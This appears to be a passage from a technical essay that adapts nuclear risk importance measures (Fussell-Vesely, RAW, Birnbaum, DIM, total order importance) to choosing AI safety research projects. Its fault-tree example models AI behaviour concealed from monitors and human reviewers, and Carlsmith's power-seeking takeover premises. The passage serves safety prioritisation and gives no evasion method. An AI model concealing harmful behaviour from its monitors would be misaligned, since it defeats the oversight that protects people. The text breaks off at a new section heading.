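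The nuclear thresholds would flag all four events in the developer's tree, since every F-V is far above 0.005. They were designed to separate a few important components from a very large number of unimportant ones, which is a different problem from ranking a short list of research proposals.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the model

A year earlier, in *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), ACRS had worked through an example that shows a weakness in both measures. An initiating event occurs 0.01 times a year, and a single protection system is unavailable 1% of the time. The core damage frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year. Every accident requires the protection system to fail, so its F-V is 1. If the system were always unavailable, the frequency would rise to 0.01 a year, so its RAW is 100.

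Now suppose the plant adds more protection systems, all of which must fail before an accident occurs. One extra system with the same unavailability would cut the core damage frequency to 0.000001 a year. The plant then relies much less on the original system, yet that system's F-V is still 1 and its RAW is still 100, because the new system's unavailability multiplies both the top and the bottom of each ratio and cancels out. B, however, falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 a year.

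The committee then returned to the original plant and added a path unrelated to the protection system. Earthquakes and other external events contribute 0.001 a year, ten times as much as the internal accidents. Neither the original system nor the accidents it prevents have changed, and this time B stays the same, but the system's F-V drops from 1 to 0.09 and its RAW from 100 to 10.

ACRS was concerned that the dominant term is often the least reliable one. Analysts tend to make pessimistic assumptions about fires, earthquakes and human error, where their methods are weaker, and an inflated estimate in one part of the model makes everything else look unimportant. In one such case, the NEI guideline has analysts calculate the measures with and without a dominant flooding estimate, and flag a component if it passes a threshold either time.

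This "masking" matters less for ranking projects within one model. Suppose the developer's analyst adds a third path, misuse by ordinary customers, with a rough estimate of 0.36 incidents a year. R rises to 0.4. F-V falls to 0.075 for training, monitoring and review and to 0.025 for theft, while theft's RAW falls from 25.75 to about 3.5. All the scores shrink, but the order of the four events under each measure stays the same because every score is divided by the same R. The rough estimate would distort only comparisons with fixed thresholds, with the new path, or with scores from another model.

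Comparisons between models are a more serious problem. A monitor with an F-V of 0.75 could remove 0.03 incidents a year at this developer, but only 0.0003 at a developer whose total risk is a hundred times lower. A 1998 paper quoted by ACRS made the same point, that "it does not make sense to have a universally fixed value of FV" for anyone trying to control absolute changes in risk. One remedy is to multiply F-V by R. The Electric Power Research Institute's *RAI Responses on TR 3002025288* concern its proposal to do roughly this for pipes and similar components. A component would count as low-significance if it contributed less than one in a million a year to core damage frequency, whatever its share of the total.

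### The pump line before and after improvement

Laitonen and Niemelä, of the Finnish nuclear regulator, show how the scores change as engineers improve a system. Their system starts as a single line with one pump, one valve and a pipe. The engineers then add a second pump and valve in parallel and leave the pipe unchanged.

| | Single line | With second pump and valve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system fails | 0.0101 | 0.0000211 |
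| Probability that the pipe fails | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| F-V of the pipe | about 0.001 | 0.47 |
| RAW of the pipe | 99 | 47,400 |
| B of the pipe | 1 | 1 |

The system became almost 500 times safer, and the pipe's F-V and RAW both rose by a similar factor. Someone who saw only those scores might think the pipe had become a danger.

The pair of measures can also make a component look worse after it has improved. Laitonen and Niemelä make the pipe ten times more reliable, then do the same for the second pump. The pump's F-V falls from about 0.83 to 0.33, but its RAW rises from about 835 to 3,300. If "high risk" meant an F-V above 0.1 and a RAW above 1,000, the improved pump would enter that category for the first time. This is one reason they prefer the map of B against failure probability.

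Vrbanić and colleagues interpret the rise in RAW more favourably. In their simplest example, the whole system is one component with a failure probability of 0.1. Engineers can halve the risk to 0.05 either by halving the component's failure probability, which raises its RAW from 10 to 20, or by adding a backup that works half the time, which leaves its RAW at 10. The first option leaves the system dependent on one component staying as reliable as the engineers believe, and the higher RAW rightly reflects that. Similarly, halving the probability of theft in the developer's tree would lower R to 0.035 and raise theft's RAW from 25.75 to 29.4. That increase would be a good reason to check that the new security measures keep working, but not to reject the security project.

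The rise in F-V also correctly reflects the pipe's larger share of the risk. In the improved system, the pipe accounts for nearly half of the remaining risk, so it is a sensible place to look for the next improvement. But a perfect pipe would prevent one failure in 100,000 both before and after the second line is added. A funder would see the same effect if research on training cut t from 0.2 to 0.02. R would drop to 0.013 and theft's F-V would rise from 0.25 to 0.77, but a security project could still reduce R by at most 0.01.

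### Groups of events and the 1998 exchange

ACRS quoted *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* by Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998). They argued that scores for single components have no simple relationship to the score for a group of components, so some common measures are unrealistic guides to how total risk responds when parameters change. Their other main concern was that the measures usually ignore uncertainty about the parameters.

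The first criticism holds for the developer's tree. The F-V scores of training, monitoring and review add up to 2.25, but the three together account for only 75% of the risk because they share one cut set. RAW scores are no easier to combine. RAW is 2.75 for the monitor and 1.75 for the reviewers, but if both failed for certain, R would be 0.21, giving a RAW of 5.25, which is neither the sum nor the product of the two scores. A project that affects both safeguards, such as research on concealment, therefore needs its own calculation.

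Vesely replied, and Cheok and colleagues answered in the one-page *Response to 'Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures'* (1998). According to Laitonen and Niemelä, both sides held that F-V and RAW have no direct functional relationship. Laitonen and Niemelä disagree, because the formula linking the two measures needs only the event's own probability, x. Both positions are defensible. An analyst who knows that an event has an F-V of 0.25 but doesn't know x can infer almost nothing about its RAW. But every risk model contains x, so for an analyst who has the model, RAW adds no information to F-V and x.

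In *Reservations on "ASME Risk-Based Inservice Inspection and Testing"* (1998), Vesely objected to a set of engineering criteria that used F-V, which is partly named after him, to sort components into risk categories. He warned that sorting them this way could miss important contributors and lead to unsafe conclusions, and he wanted analysts to combine importance measures with established safety and engineering principles.

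"Certain failure" can also be ambiguous when failures share a cause. ACRS pointed out that assuming one of two redundant lines is unavailable may change several other terms in the model, including common-cause failures and the chance of recovery. It doubted that analysts properly accounted for this when they calculated RAW for hundreds of components. In the tree with the logging fault, the monitor's RAW is 2.1 if the monitor alone fails. If it stops working because the log has failed, the reviewers can't see the log either, and the RAW is 3.7. An analyst calculating the monitor's RAW would have to decide which failure to assume.

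### A pure product: Carlsmith's six premises

F-V is no help for some AI risk estimates because of their structure. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The importance scores in the table follow from his probabilities but are not his own.

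| Premise | Probability | F-V | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 1 | 2.5 |
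| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage (more than $1 trillion in total) | 0.65 | 1 | 1.54 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 and describes all the numbers as unstable and subjective.

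The six premises form a single cut set. Making any one false removes all the modelled risk, so every F-V is 1 and every RRW is infinite, whatever the probabilities are. The revision to 10% therefore does not change these scores. The same is true of the four factors in the cyber risk models of Murray, Quarks and colleagues, because expected loss there is also a pure product.

The six premises remain tied when other routes to catastrophe are included. Carlsmith notes that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, so he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his estimate. Adding two points lowers the F-V of every premise to 0.72.

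RAW does separate them. In a pure product it is the reciprocal of each probability, and it ranks the premises in the same order as B. It is the factor by which the estimate would rise if someone learned that a premise was true. Learning that premise 3 was true, for example, would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 12.8%. RAW is useful for deciding which news would be most alarming, but it is a weak guide to research priorities. Premises 3 and 5 rank first because Carlsmith thinks they are the least likely, and RAW doesn't measure whether research could make them less likely.

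The RAW ranking also depends on how Carlsmith divides the argument into premises. If he had split premise 3 into two premises with a probability of about 0.63 each, the overall probability would be the same, but each would have a RAW of only 1.58 and would rank well below premise 5. He warns that the number of premises may also bias the overall estimate.

### An upper limit on what one project can achieve

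F-V is more useful as a limit than as a ranking. No improvement to a single event can do more than make it impossible, so

largest possible fall in risk = F-V × R

Removing an event completely would reduce incidents by B times the event's present probability, so the largest possible reductions are 0.01 incidents a year for theft and 0.03 each for training, monitoring and review.

A funder can use these limits to reject projects without forecasting their results. A monitor project that cut the miss probability from 0.3 to 0.15 would lower R by 0.015. If the funder is confident of that result, it can reject a security project that costs the same without estimating what that project would achieve, because even complete success would lower R by less. This works even if the analyst uses the cut-set definition of F-V in a model with overlapping cut sets, since that definition can only overstate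 what removal would achieve.

The limit applies to one event at a time and to improvements on the present situation. A project on concealment affects both the monitor and the reviewers, so its limit comes from all the cut sets that contain either event, again 0.03 here, not 0.06. If security would deteriorate without further work, the value of that work includes the deterioration it prevents, which can far exceed 0.01.

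When the limits are equal, as they are for training, monitoring and review, F-V can rank the projects only with an added assumption about how far each probability will move. Ranking them by F-V alone means assuming that every project would cut its event's probability by the same proportion.

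## The differential importance measure

The differential importance measure (DIM) makes assumptions of this kind explicit. The analyst states how much each probability would change relative to the others, and DIM gives each probability's share of the resulting change in total risk. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001) proposed it in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* for changes that affect several basic events at once, or a property on which those events depend. A new maintenance schedule for all of a plant's pumps is one such change. Research that makes it harder for AI models to conceal harmful behaviour is another, because it would help both the monitor and the human reviewers.

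The older measures handle such changes badly. A year earlier, ACRS had warned that a group of components can matter to risk even if no single component does. It also pointed out that statisticians had methods for testing a risk model's sensitivity to its elementary inputs, such as failure rates. The NRC's guidance on plant changes, quoted in Borgonovo's *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (2008), says that a contributor's rank need not reflect how much the risk would change if that contributor changed, which is also a problem for a research funder.

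### Shares of a small change in risk

Write dx for a small change in an event's probability x. If all n probabilities move a little, the change in R is approximately the sum of the separate effects:

dR = B₁dx₁ + B₂dx₂ + … + Bₙdxₙ

The DIM of an event is its own term divided by the whole sum:

DIM of event j = Bⱼdxⱼ / dR

The shares of all the events add up to one, because their numerators add up to dR. For the same reason, the share of any group is the sum of its members' shares. Only the relative sizes of the changes matter, since doubling every dx doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

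Suppose every probability in the developer's tree falls by 0.001. The change in theft lowers R by 0.001, and the changes in the other three lower it by 0.00015 (training), 0.0001 (monitoring) and 0.00006 (review). The total is 0.00131, so theft's share is 0.001/0.00131, or about 0.76. In general, if every dx is the same, it cancels out and DIM becomes B divided by the sum of all the B values, which gives the same ranking as Birnbaum importance.

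Now suppose that every probability falls by 1% of its present value. Training, monitoring and review each lower R by 0.0003 and theft lowers it by 0.0001, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Here each dx is proportional to x, and DIM becomes Bx divided by the sum of all the Bx values. This gives the same ranking as criticality importance, which is

criticality importance = Bx / R

Economists call this ratio an elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in an input. In reliability, according to Wolfram's *CriticalityFailureImportance*, it is the probability that the component caused the system failure, given that the system has failed. The ratio is 0.75 for each of T, M and V, and these values can sum to more than one because all three failures are necessary for the same incident.

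In a standard PRA model, where R = ax + b and B = a, criticality importance also equals F-V. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, points out that DIM's link to criticality importance holds for any model, but its link to F-V depends on this linear form.

### What each older ranking assumes

The last column below adds a third set of changes, based on a funder's hypothetical forecast that research would cut the monitor's miss probability by 3%, the probability of theft by 5%, and the other two probabilities by 1% each.

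| Event | Equal amounts | Equal proportions | Funder's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (theft and misuse) | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| T (training leaves harmful behaviour) | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| M (monitor misses it) | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| V (human review misses it) | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The same fault tree produces three different orders. Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018) conclude in *Which parameters are important?* that ranking by derivatives is equivalent to assuming equal changes, and ranking by elasticities is equivalent to assuming proportional ones. A funder who ranks safeguards by B or F-V alone is therefore making an assumption about what research does, perhaps without noticing. Some practical guidance states the assumption openly, such as PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis*, which recommends Birnbaum importance if the same effort would reduce each event's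 unavailability by a set amount.

"Equivalent" is slightly too strong, because other sets of changes can produce the same order. Theft has ten times the monitor's B, so it ranks higher unless the monitor's miss probability would fall more than ten times as far as the probability of theft. The ratio of the two falls is 1 if the probabilities fall by equal amounts and 30 if they fall by equal proportions. A funder can choose between the two projects without knowing either fall precisely, as long as the ratio is clearly above or below ten.

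Neither standard assumption is obviously right for research. When failure rates differ as widely as they do here, assuming equal proportional changes seems more reasonable than assuming changes of equal size, but there is no general reason why projects on different safeguards should achieve the same percentage change. How much research changes these probabilities is an empirical question.

The choice can change the ranking a great deal in larger models. Borgonovo compared the two rankings for 20 basic events from the PRA of a nuclear plant. The event ranked first under equal proportions came seventh under equal amounts, and the one ranked fifteenth came first. A correlation coefficient that gives extra weight to the top ranks was −0.32, so the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions. He made up the events' probabilities to demonstrate the method, so the comparison shows that such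 reversals are possible but not how common they are. An analyst who already has F-V scores can test other assumptions about the changes without running the risk model again. Dividing each score by its event's probability gives numbers proportional to B, and the analyst can then apply any set of relative changes to them.

Like B, the assumption that all parameters change by equal amounts makes sense only if they have the same units. Assuming equal proportional changes avoids this problem but, like F-V, gives every factor in a pure product the same importance. Each of the four factors in the cyber risk models of Murray, Quarks and colleagues would get 0.25, and each of Carlsmith's six premises would get one sixth. DIM can rank the factors in such a product only if the analyst has some reason to expect different percentage changes.

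### Groups of events

The DIM is additive, so a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. Under equal proportions, the monitor and the reviewers together have a DIM of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Their joint F-V is 0.75, the same as for either one alone, because they share a cut set. Borgonovo gives the general rule that F-V scores add for events under the same OR gate, but a group under the same AND gate scores no higher than one of its members.

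Both results are correct, but for changes of different sizes. Cutting both miss probabilities by 1% lowers R by about 0.0006, twice as much as cutting only one by 1%. Eliminating both lowers R by 0.03, the same as eliminating one. F-V would therefore undervalue research that improved both checks slightly, and DIM would overvalue research that nearly perfected them.

B is the slope of R with respect to a single probability, so it has no group version. When two probabilities change, the effect on R depends on how much each one changes. Lowering both m and v by 0.001 lowers R by about 0.00016, but lowering m by 0.002 and v by 0.001 lowers it by about 0.00026. The pair has no single slope until the ratio between the two changes is fixed, and DIM requires the analyst to fix it.

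An analyst could try to extend the other definition of B to two events by subtracting the risk when both are impossible from the risk when both are certain. For the monitor and reviewers this gives 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20, the probability that their joint failure is critical. This figure is meaningful, but it is not a slope, and it differs from the sum of the two B scores, which is 0.16. Borgonovo illustrates the difficulty with a component that has three independent failure modes, any of which disables it. If each mode has a probability of 0.1, B is 0.81 for one mode and the extended version is 0.9 for two. Adding the separate scores for two modes would give 1.62, which is too large to be a probability.

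A group's DIM depends on how finely the analyst divides the model. Suppose again that the monitor consists of two filters and fails only if both miss. If the probability of every basic event falls by 1%, each filter's miss probability falls by 1% and the monitor's failure probability falls by about 2%. The monitor's share rises from 0.3 to 0.46, although the monitor is the same. Borgonovo proves that a component's DIM equals the sum of the DIMs of its basic events, and this still holds here. The share changes because reducing every filter's miss probability by 1% is a different assumption from reducing every safeguard's failure probability by 1%. An analyst should therefore specify the changes at the level where the research project would act.

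### Parameters behind several events

The same method works for a parameter that affects several events. In the earlier example, the measure of concealment s determines both miss probabilities, m = 0.3s and v = 0.5s, and s = 1 at present. A 1% fall in s lowers both probabilities by 1%, so R falls by about 0.0006. If t, s and w all fall by 1%, their shares of the change in R are 0.3 for training, 0.6 for concealment and 0.1 for theft. F-V can be extended to parameters by counting every term of R that contains them, but it then gives training and concealment the same score of 0.75, because both appear in the term 0.15ts² and F-V doesn't account for s being squared.

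In a similar example in Borgonovo's 2008 paper, three components with failure rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ must all survive for a time T. The probability that all three survive is the product of three exponentials, so F-V is 1 for every rate. Under equal proportions, the DIM of each rate is that rate divided by the sum of all three. Rates in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 would have DIMs of one sixth, one third and one half. The paper also notes that RAW has no equivalent for parameters. RAW treats an event as certain to occur, but no value of a failure rate, or of concealment, corresponds to certainty.

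Identical components also share parameters. If a plant has two pumps of the same type and their failure rate is uncertain, the two estimates are perfectly correlated, because any error in one is also in the other. The paper concludes that the analyst should model a change to such components as one change to their common failure rate, not as two separate changes. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that ran copies of one monitor at several points in a system.

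### Risk models that run as simulations

Some risk models have no simple formula for R and instead simulate many possible histories. Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues extend DIM to such models, using the average output as the risk metric. They estimate every derivative from a single set of simulated histories, so the number of runs does not grow with the number of parameters. For each parameter, they weight each history's outcome by how much more or less likely that history would become if the parameter rose slightly, and average the results.

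The paper's first example is a system of two components whose lifetimes each depend on a scale, in units of time, and a shape, which is a pure number. The four derivatives have different units, so they cannot be compared directly. If every parameter changes by the same proportion, the two parameters of component 1 have shares of 0.57 and 0.04, and those of component 2 have 0.23 and 0.16, so component 1 is more important, with a total of 0.61 against 0.39. The paper describes the system as lasting until both components fail, but its average lifetime of 0.732 is shorter than that of either component alone. The figures fit a system that stops at the first failure. If the system did last until both failed, component 2 would be more important.

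The method also shows how much a ranking can depend on assuming that the inputs are independent. In a model of a large coolant leak at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, the team described 31 uncertain inputs by the means and variances of their logarithms. With independent inputs, the means accounted for nearly all of the change in the expected frequency of core damage. When the team set every correlation to 0.25, the correlations accounted for a share of 0.32 and the means for only 0.49.

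### Negative shares and large changes

When the team set the correlations to 0.75, the shares were 0.46 for the means, 1.29 for the correlations and −0.75 for the variances. These still add up to one, but they aren't ordinary shares, since one is negative and another is greater than one. A negative share means that the parameter's change moves risk in the opposite direction from the total change. If the effects nearly cancel, dR is close to zero and the shares become very large. If they cancel exactly, DIM is undefined.

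This could easily happen with AI safeguards. In the earlier example, where a better monitor left only subtle cases to the reviewers, m fell by 0.15 and v rose by 0.2. To first order, the monitor lowers R by 0.015 and the reviewers raise it by 0.012, a net fall of 0.003. The monitor's DIM is therefore 5 and the reviewers' is −4. The absolute changes are easier to interpret here than the shares.

The net figure is also wrong, because R falls by 0.009. DIM is a first-order measure, so it leaves out interaction terms. This is harmless when each project changes a single event, but not when several probabilities change together. If research halved all four probabilities in the developer's tree, the first-order estimate of the fall in R would be 0.05, more than the total risk of 0.04. The true fall would be about 0.031. *Accounting for components interactions in the differential importance measure*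 (Zio and Podofillini, 2006) adds the interactions between pairs of components, which can change the ranking.

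## The case for ranking by the change a project would make

A research project usually makes more than a tiny improvement to a safeguard but does not perfect it. It might cut the monitor's miss probability from 0.3 to 0.2. A funder willing to forecast the new probability can put it into the risk model and calculate the new risk. Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Importance measures with finite changes*, distinguish finite changes such as this reduction, which have a definite size, from the small changes behind B and DIM and the drastic ones behind RAW and RRW.

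### One project and one probability

The simplest measure of this kind starts from improvement potential, the fall in risk if an event became impossible. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, write it as B times the event's probability. This is the upper limit already calculated for each event in the developer's tree. Rausand notes that in practice engineers cannot make a component perfect. He therefore substitutes a realistic new failure probability, such as the state of the art for that type of component, and calls the resulting fall in risk the credible improvement potential:

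credible improvement potential = R(present x) − R(new x) = B × (present x − new x)

The second step is exact because R is linear in x. This is the quantity needed to answer the original ranking question, under a different name.

Xie and Shen had made a similar argument in *On ranking of system components with respect to different improvement actions* (1989), where they suggested a different ranking for each kind of improvement and gave a simple example in which the rankings differ considerably. They held that an analyst cannot use B directly, though their own measure is closely connected to it. A 2020 review by Si, Zhao and colleagues, *Recent advances in system reliability optimization driven by importance measures*, gives that measure as B times the change in the component's reliability, which is the same product as Rausand's.

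The review also lists a measure for a different action, adding a backup. If the backup fails with probability c, independently of the original, then both fail with probability cx, and risk falls by Bx(1 − c). Suppose the developer could give each safeguard a second layer exactly as good as the first. R would fall by 0.024 for training, 0.021 for monitoring, 0.015 for review and 0.0099 for security, so security comes last. If the developer could instead take 0.005 off any one of the four probabilities, security would come first by a wide margin. (The independence assumption is generous for AI safeguards, since a second copy of a monitor would probably miss many of the same cases.)

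Real proposals are unlikely to follow a single pattern. Suppose that four teams each propose a project, and that the funder accepts these forecasts.

| Project | Present probability | New probability | Change | B | Fall in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (M) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| Human review (V) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Training (T) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
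| Security (W) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |

Theft has by far the highest Birnbaum importance, yet the security project has the lowest value. Fussell-Vesely importance also ranks theft last, but it gives the other three events equal scores, even though their projects differ in value by a factor of 3.6.

The condition for such a reversal is simple. Suppose event 1 has a higher B than event 2, and write Δ for the amount by which each project lowers its event's probability. The project on event 2 still reduces risk more if

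Δ₂ / Δ₁ > B₁ / B₂

For monitoring and theft, the left-hand side is 0.27/0.005 = 54 and the right-hand side is 10. A ranking by F-V can reverse in the same way, but with percentage cuts instead of absolute ones. The monitor's F-V is three times that of theft, so a security project that halves the probability of theft beats any monitor project that cuts the miss probability by less than a sixth.

Reversals of the Birnbaum ranking are likely to be common, because events with a high B often have little room to improve. On a path where every safeguard must fail, B for each event is the path's probability divided by the event's own probability. Multiplying B by Δ gives the path's probability times the percentage cut in the event's probability, so a funder comparing projects on the same path needs only the percentage cuts. The projects on monitoring, review and training cut their events' probabilities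 by 90%, 50% and 25%, so they cut the path's probability of 0.03 by the same percentages.

### Cost

If the projects cost different amounts, the funder can divide each fall in risk by the project's cost. Suppose monitoring costs $9 million, review and training cost $3 million each, and security costs $0.5 million. The falls per million dollars are 0.003 for monitoring, 0.005 for review, 0.0025 for training and 0.010 for security. The security project now ranks first, as it did by B, but only because it is cheap, and at $5 million it would rank last again.

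*Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with costs for the airlock of a nuclear plant. One of the airlock's valves fails with probability 0.0001. A calibration test costs 30 units a year and makes failure ten times less likely, while a sensor costs 40 and makes it a hundred times less likely. Together they cost 60 and make it ten thousand times less likely. RRW can be used to identify the valve as the place to start, but not to choose between the test and the sensor, because it scores events and both actions concern the same event.

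Dividing by cost does separate them. The test removes 90% of the valve's failure probability, or 3% per unit of cost. The sensor removes 99%, about 2.5% per unit, and the pair removes 99.99%, about 1.7% per unit. The sensor prevents only a tenth more failures than the test, even though it leaves a failure probability ten times smaller. Similarly, after the developer's monitor project has cut the miss probability from 0.3 to 0.03, another tenfold improvement would lower R by only 0.0027, about half as much as the security project would.

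### Projects that change several probabilities

A single multiplication by B is no longer enough when several probabilities change together. The full expression adds a term for every pair of changes, every group of three, and so on:

change in R = Σ BᵢΔxᵢ + Σ JᵢⱼΔxᵢΔxⱼ + …

Here Δx is negative for a reduction. Jᵢⱼ, the joint importance of events i and j, is the amount by which B for one event changes per unit change in the probability of the other. Borgonovo (2010), in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants*, proves that this expansion is exact and has finitely many terms for any system. If the analyst neglects overlaps between cut sets, the last terms involve as many events as the largest minimal cut set, so the developer's tree needs terms for groups of at most three events.

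B for the monitor is tv, so the joint importance of the monitor and the reviewers is t = 0.2. If research halved both miss probabilities, the change in R would be

(0.10 × −0.15) + (0.06 × −0.25) + (0.2 × −0.15 × −0.25) = −0.015 − 0.015 + 0.0075 = −0.0225

The derivatives alone give a reduction of 0.030, which is a third too large. The joint importance is positive, meaning that each failure makes the other more harmful, so improving one check helps less once the other has improved.

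Events that never appear in the same minimal cut set have a joint importance of zero if the cut sets' probabilities are simply added. The developer can therefore add the benefit of a security project to that of any other project without correction. In a larger model, this would let an analyst see which projects could interact before calculating anything.

The expansion also handles projects with side effects. In the earlier case of a better monitor that leaves the subtle cases to the reviewers, the derivatives alone gave a net fall of only 0.003. The two changes go in opposite directions, so the interaction term is negative (0.2 × −0.15 × 0.2 = −0.006). Including it gives the correct fall of 0.009, so the project is better than the derivatives alone indicate.

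Stopping the expansion too early can also cause errors. Zio and Podofillini's extension of DIM includes pairs of changes but no larger groups. In the earlier case where research halves all four probabilities, adding the pairs gives an estimated fall in R of 0.0275, below the true figure of 0.03125. The pairs overcorrect because the omitted three-way term has the opposite sign. Unlike DIM, the second-order measure is not additive, because it counts the interaction between two events in the scores of both.

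### Individual and total effects

Calculating every interaction soon becomes impractical. With n parameters the expansion can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, more than a million for 20 parameters. Borgonovo and Smith avoid this by giving each parameter three numbers. Written as reductions in risk, they are:

individual effect = R(nothing changed) − R(only this parameter changed)

total effect = R(everything changed except this parameter) − R(everything changed)

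interaction effect = total effect − individual effect

The total effect contains every term of the expansion that involves the parameter. Dividing it by the whole change in R gives total order importance, the share of the change that would disappear if only this parameter stayed where it was. The analyst runs the model once with nothing changed, once with everything changed, n times with one parameter changed and n times with all but one changed. This makes 2n + 2 runs, about as many as calculating RAW and RRW for every event.

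If all four of the proposed projects succeeded, R would fall from 0.04 to about 0.0061, a reduction of 0.0339.

| Project | Individual effect | Total effect | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.0270 | 0.0101 | −0.0169 |
| Human review | 0.0150 | 0.0011 | −0.0139 |
| Training | 0.0075 | 0.0004 | −0.0071 |
| Security | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0 |

The individual effect is what a project would achieve if the funder supported nothing else. The total effect is what the funder would lose by cancelling that project while the other three went ahead. Security ranks last by individual effect and second by total effect, because the other three projects reduce the same risk, so each leaves less for the others to reduce, while only security addresses the theft path.

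This matters when the funder can afford more than one project. Suppose all four cost the same and the funder can support two. The two with the largest individual effects, monitoring and review, would together lower R by 0.0285, while monitoring and security would lower it by 0.032. Once the monitor misses only 3% of cases, the path through training, monitoring and review accounts for only 0.003 incidents a year, so even a perfect review process could remove no more than that.

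The total effects, as shares of the whole reduction, are 0.30 for monitoring, 0.15 for security, 0.03 for review and 0.01 for training. These shares add up to about 0.5 and the individual shares add up to 1.6, so neither set can be used to divide up credit. For very small changes, the interactions vanish and both sets approach DIM.

Borgonovo and Smith (2010), in *Total Order Reliability in PSA*, show that F-V equals total order importance when the change takes a system from perfect reliability to its present state. Their example is a system that fails if any two of its three components fail, with failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The F-V scores are 0.39, 0.69 and 0.80. If every failure probability rises by 10%, the total order scores are 0.21, 0.38 and 0.44, which rank the components in the same order. But if the first component's probability doubles while the other two still rise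 by 10%, its total order score becomes 0.73 and it moves from last place to first. Its F-V stays at 0.39, because F-V is a share of the present risk and does not depend on the planned changes.

The same calculation works for a project that changes several parameters. Borgonovo and Smith show that an analyst can put the parameters into groups and treat each group as a single variable, which takes two runs per group, plus two more. A funder could make each project a group, unless two projects would improve the same monitor, because each parameter may belong to only one group. In that case, the funder could treat each project as a switch that is on or off, since the definitions require only the value of R for a given set of successful projects.

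### Choosing a set of projects

Even a list ordered by reduction per dollar can lead to a poor choice under a fixed budget. With the costs above and $9 million to spend, a funder working down the list would choose security and review, skip monitoring because too little money would remain, and then add training. Together these three projects would lower R by about 0.024, less than the 0.027 from spending the whole budget on monitoring. This happens partly because each project must be funded in full or not at all, and partly because review and training reduce the same risk.

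With four projects, the funder can check all 16 combinations. For larger problems, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, developed an algorithm that searches for the combinations with the lowest risk at each level of cost. They tested it on the airlock, and at several cost levels it left considerably lower risk than choosing actions by importance measures. In the importance-measure procedure they used, experts find the riskiest event, choose an action for it, recalculate and repeat, and consider cost and feasibility only afterwards. The comparison is evidence against ranking events first and choosing actions later. It is weaker evidence against ranking the actions themselves by how much each would reduce risk, although the $9 million example shows that this can fail too.

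The search also allows for actions that work better together. The calibration test and the sensor would make valve failure a thousand times less likely if their separate effects multiplied, but Mancuso and colleagues assume that together they make it ten thousand times less likely. A list that scores the two actions separately can't include this extra reduction. For AI safeguards, someone would have to estimate such joint effects, which seems harder than estimating the separate ones.

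### One parameter behind several safeguards

Interactions can also arise from a single change. Suppose the developer replaces the human reviewers with a second monitor that uses the same detection method as the first. Each monitor misses harmful behaviour with probability q = 0.4, and for a given q their misses are independent. Leaving theft aside,

R = 0.2q² = 0.032

Research that halved q from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce R to 0.008, removing 75% of the risk. The derivative of R with respect to q is 0.4q = 0.16. Multiplying it by the change of 0.2 gives a reduction of 0.032, or 100% of the risk, even though the detector would still miss a fifth of cases. Rausand recommends this derivative for measuring sensitivity to a failure rate that several components share. It works well for small changes but overestimates the benefit of halving q.

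The error grows with the number of safeguards that share the parameter. If k safeguards share q and all must fail for harm to occur, R is proportional to qᵏ. Cutting q by a fraction f then removes 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ of the risk, whereas the derivative gives an estimate of kf.

| Cut in q | Two safeguards: derivative | Two safeguards: true | Three safeguards: derivative | Three safeguards: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
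| 10% | 20% | 19% | 30% | 27% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 150% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 180% | 99% | 270% | 99.9% |

The derivative overstates the reduction by more than a tenth once the cut exceeds about 18% for two safeguards, or about 9% for three.

An error of this size can change which project ranks first. Suppose a detection project would halve q and a training project would lower t from 0.2 to 0.04. The training project changes a single event, so its reduction is exactly 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256. The derivative gives the detection project a reduction of 0.032, which would rank it first, but its actual reduction is 0.024, so the training project is better. A funder who multiplied each change by its derivative would choose wrongly, even knowing the size of both changes.

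Shared parameters are still good targets for research. Halving q removes three quarters of the risk on this path, while halving t removes only half. Research on a detection method that several safeguards use therefore has an advantage over research on one event, if the percentage improvements are similar. This advantage is smaller than the derivative implies, and it shrinks as the improvement gets larger.

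### The lunar-mission study

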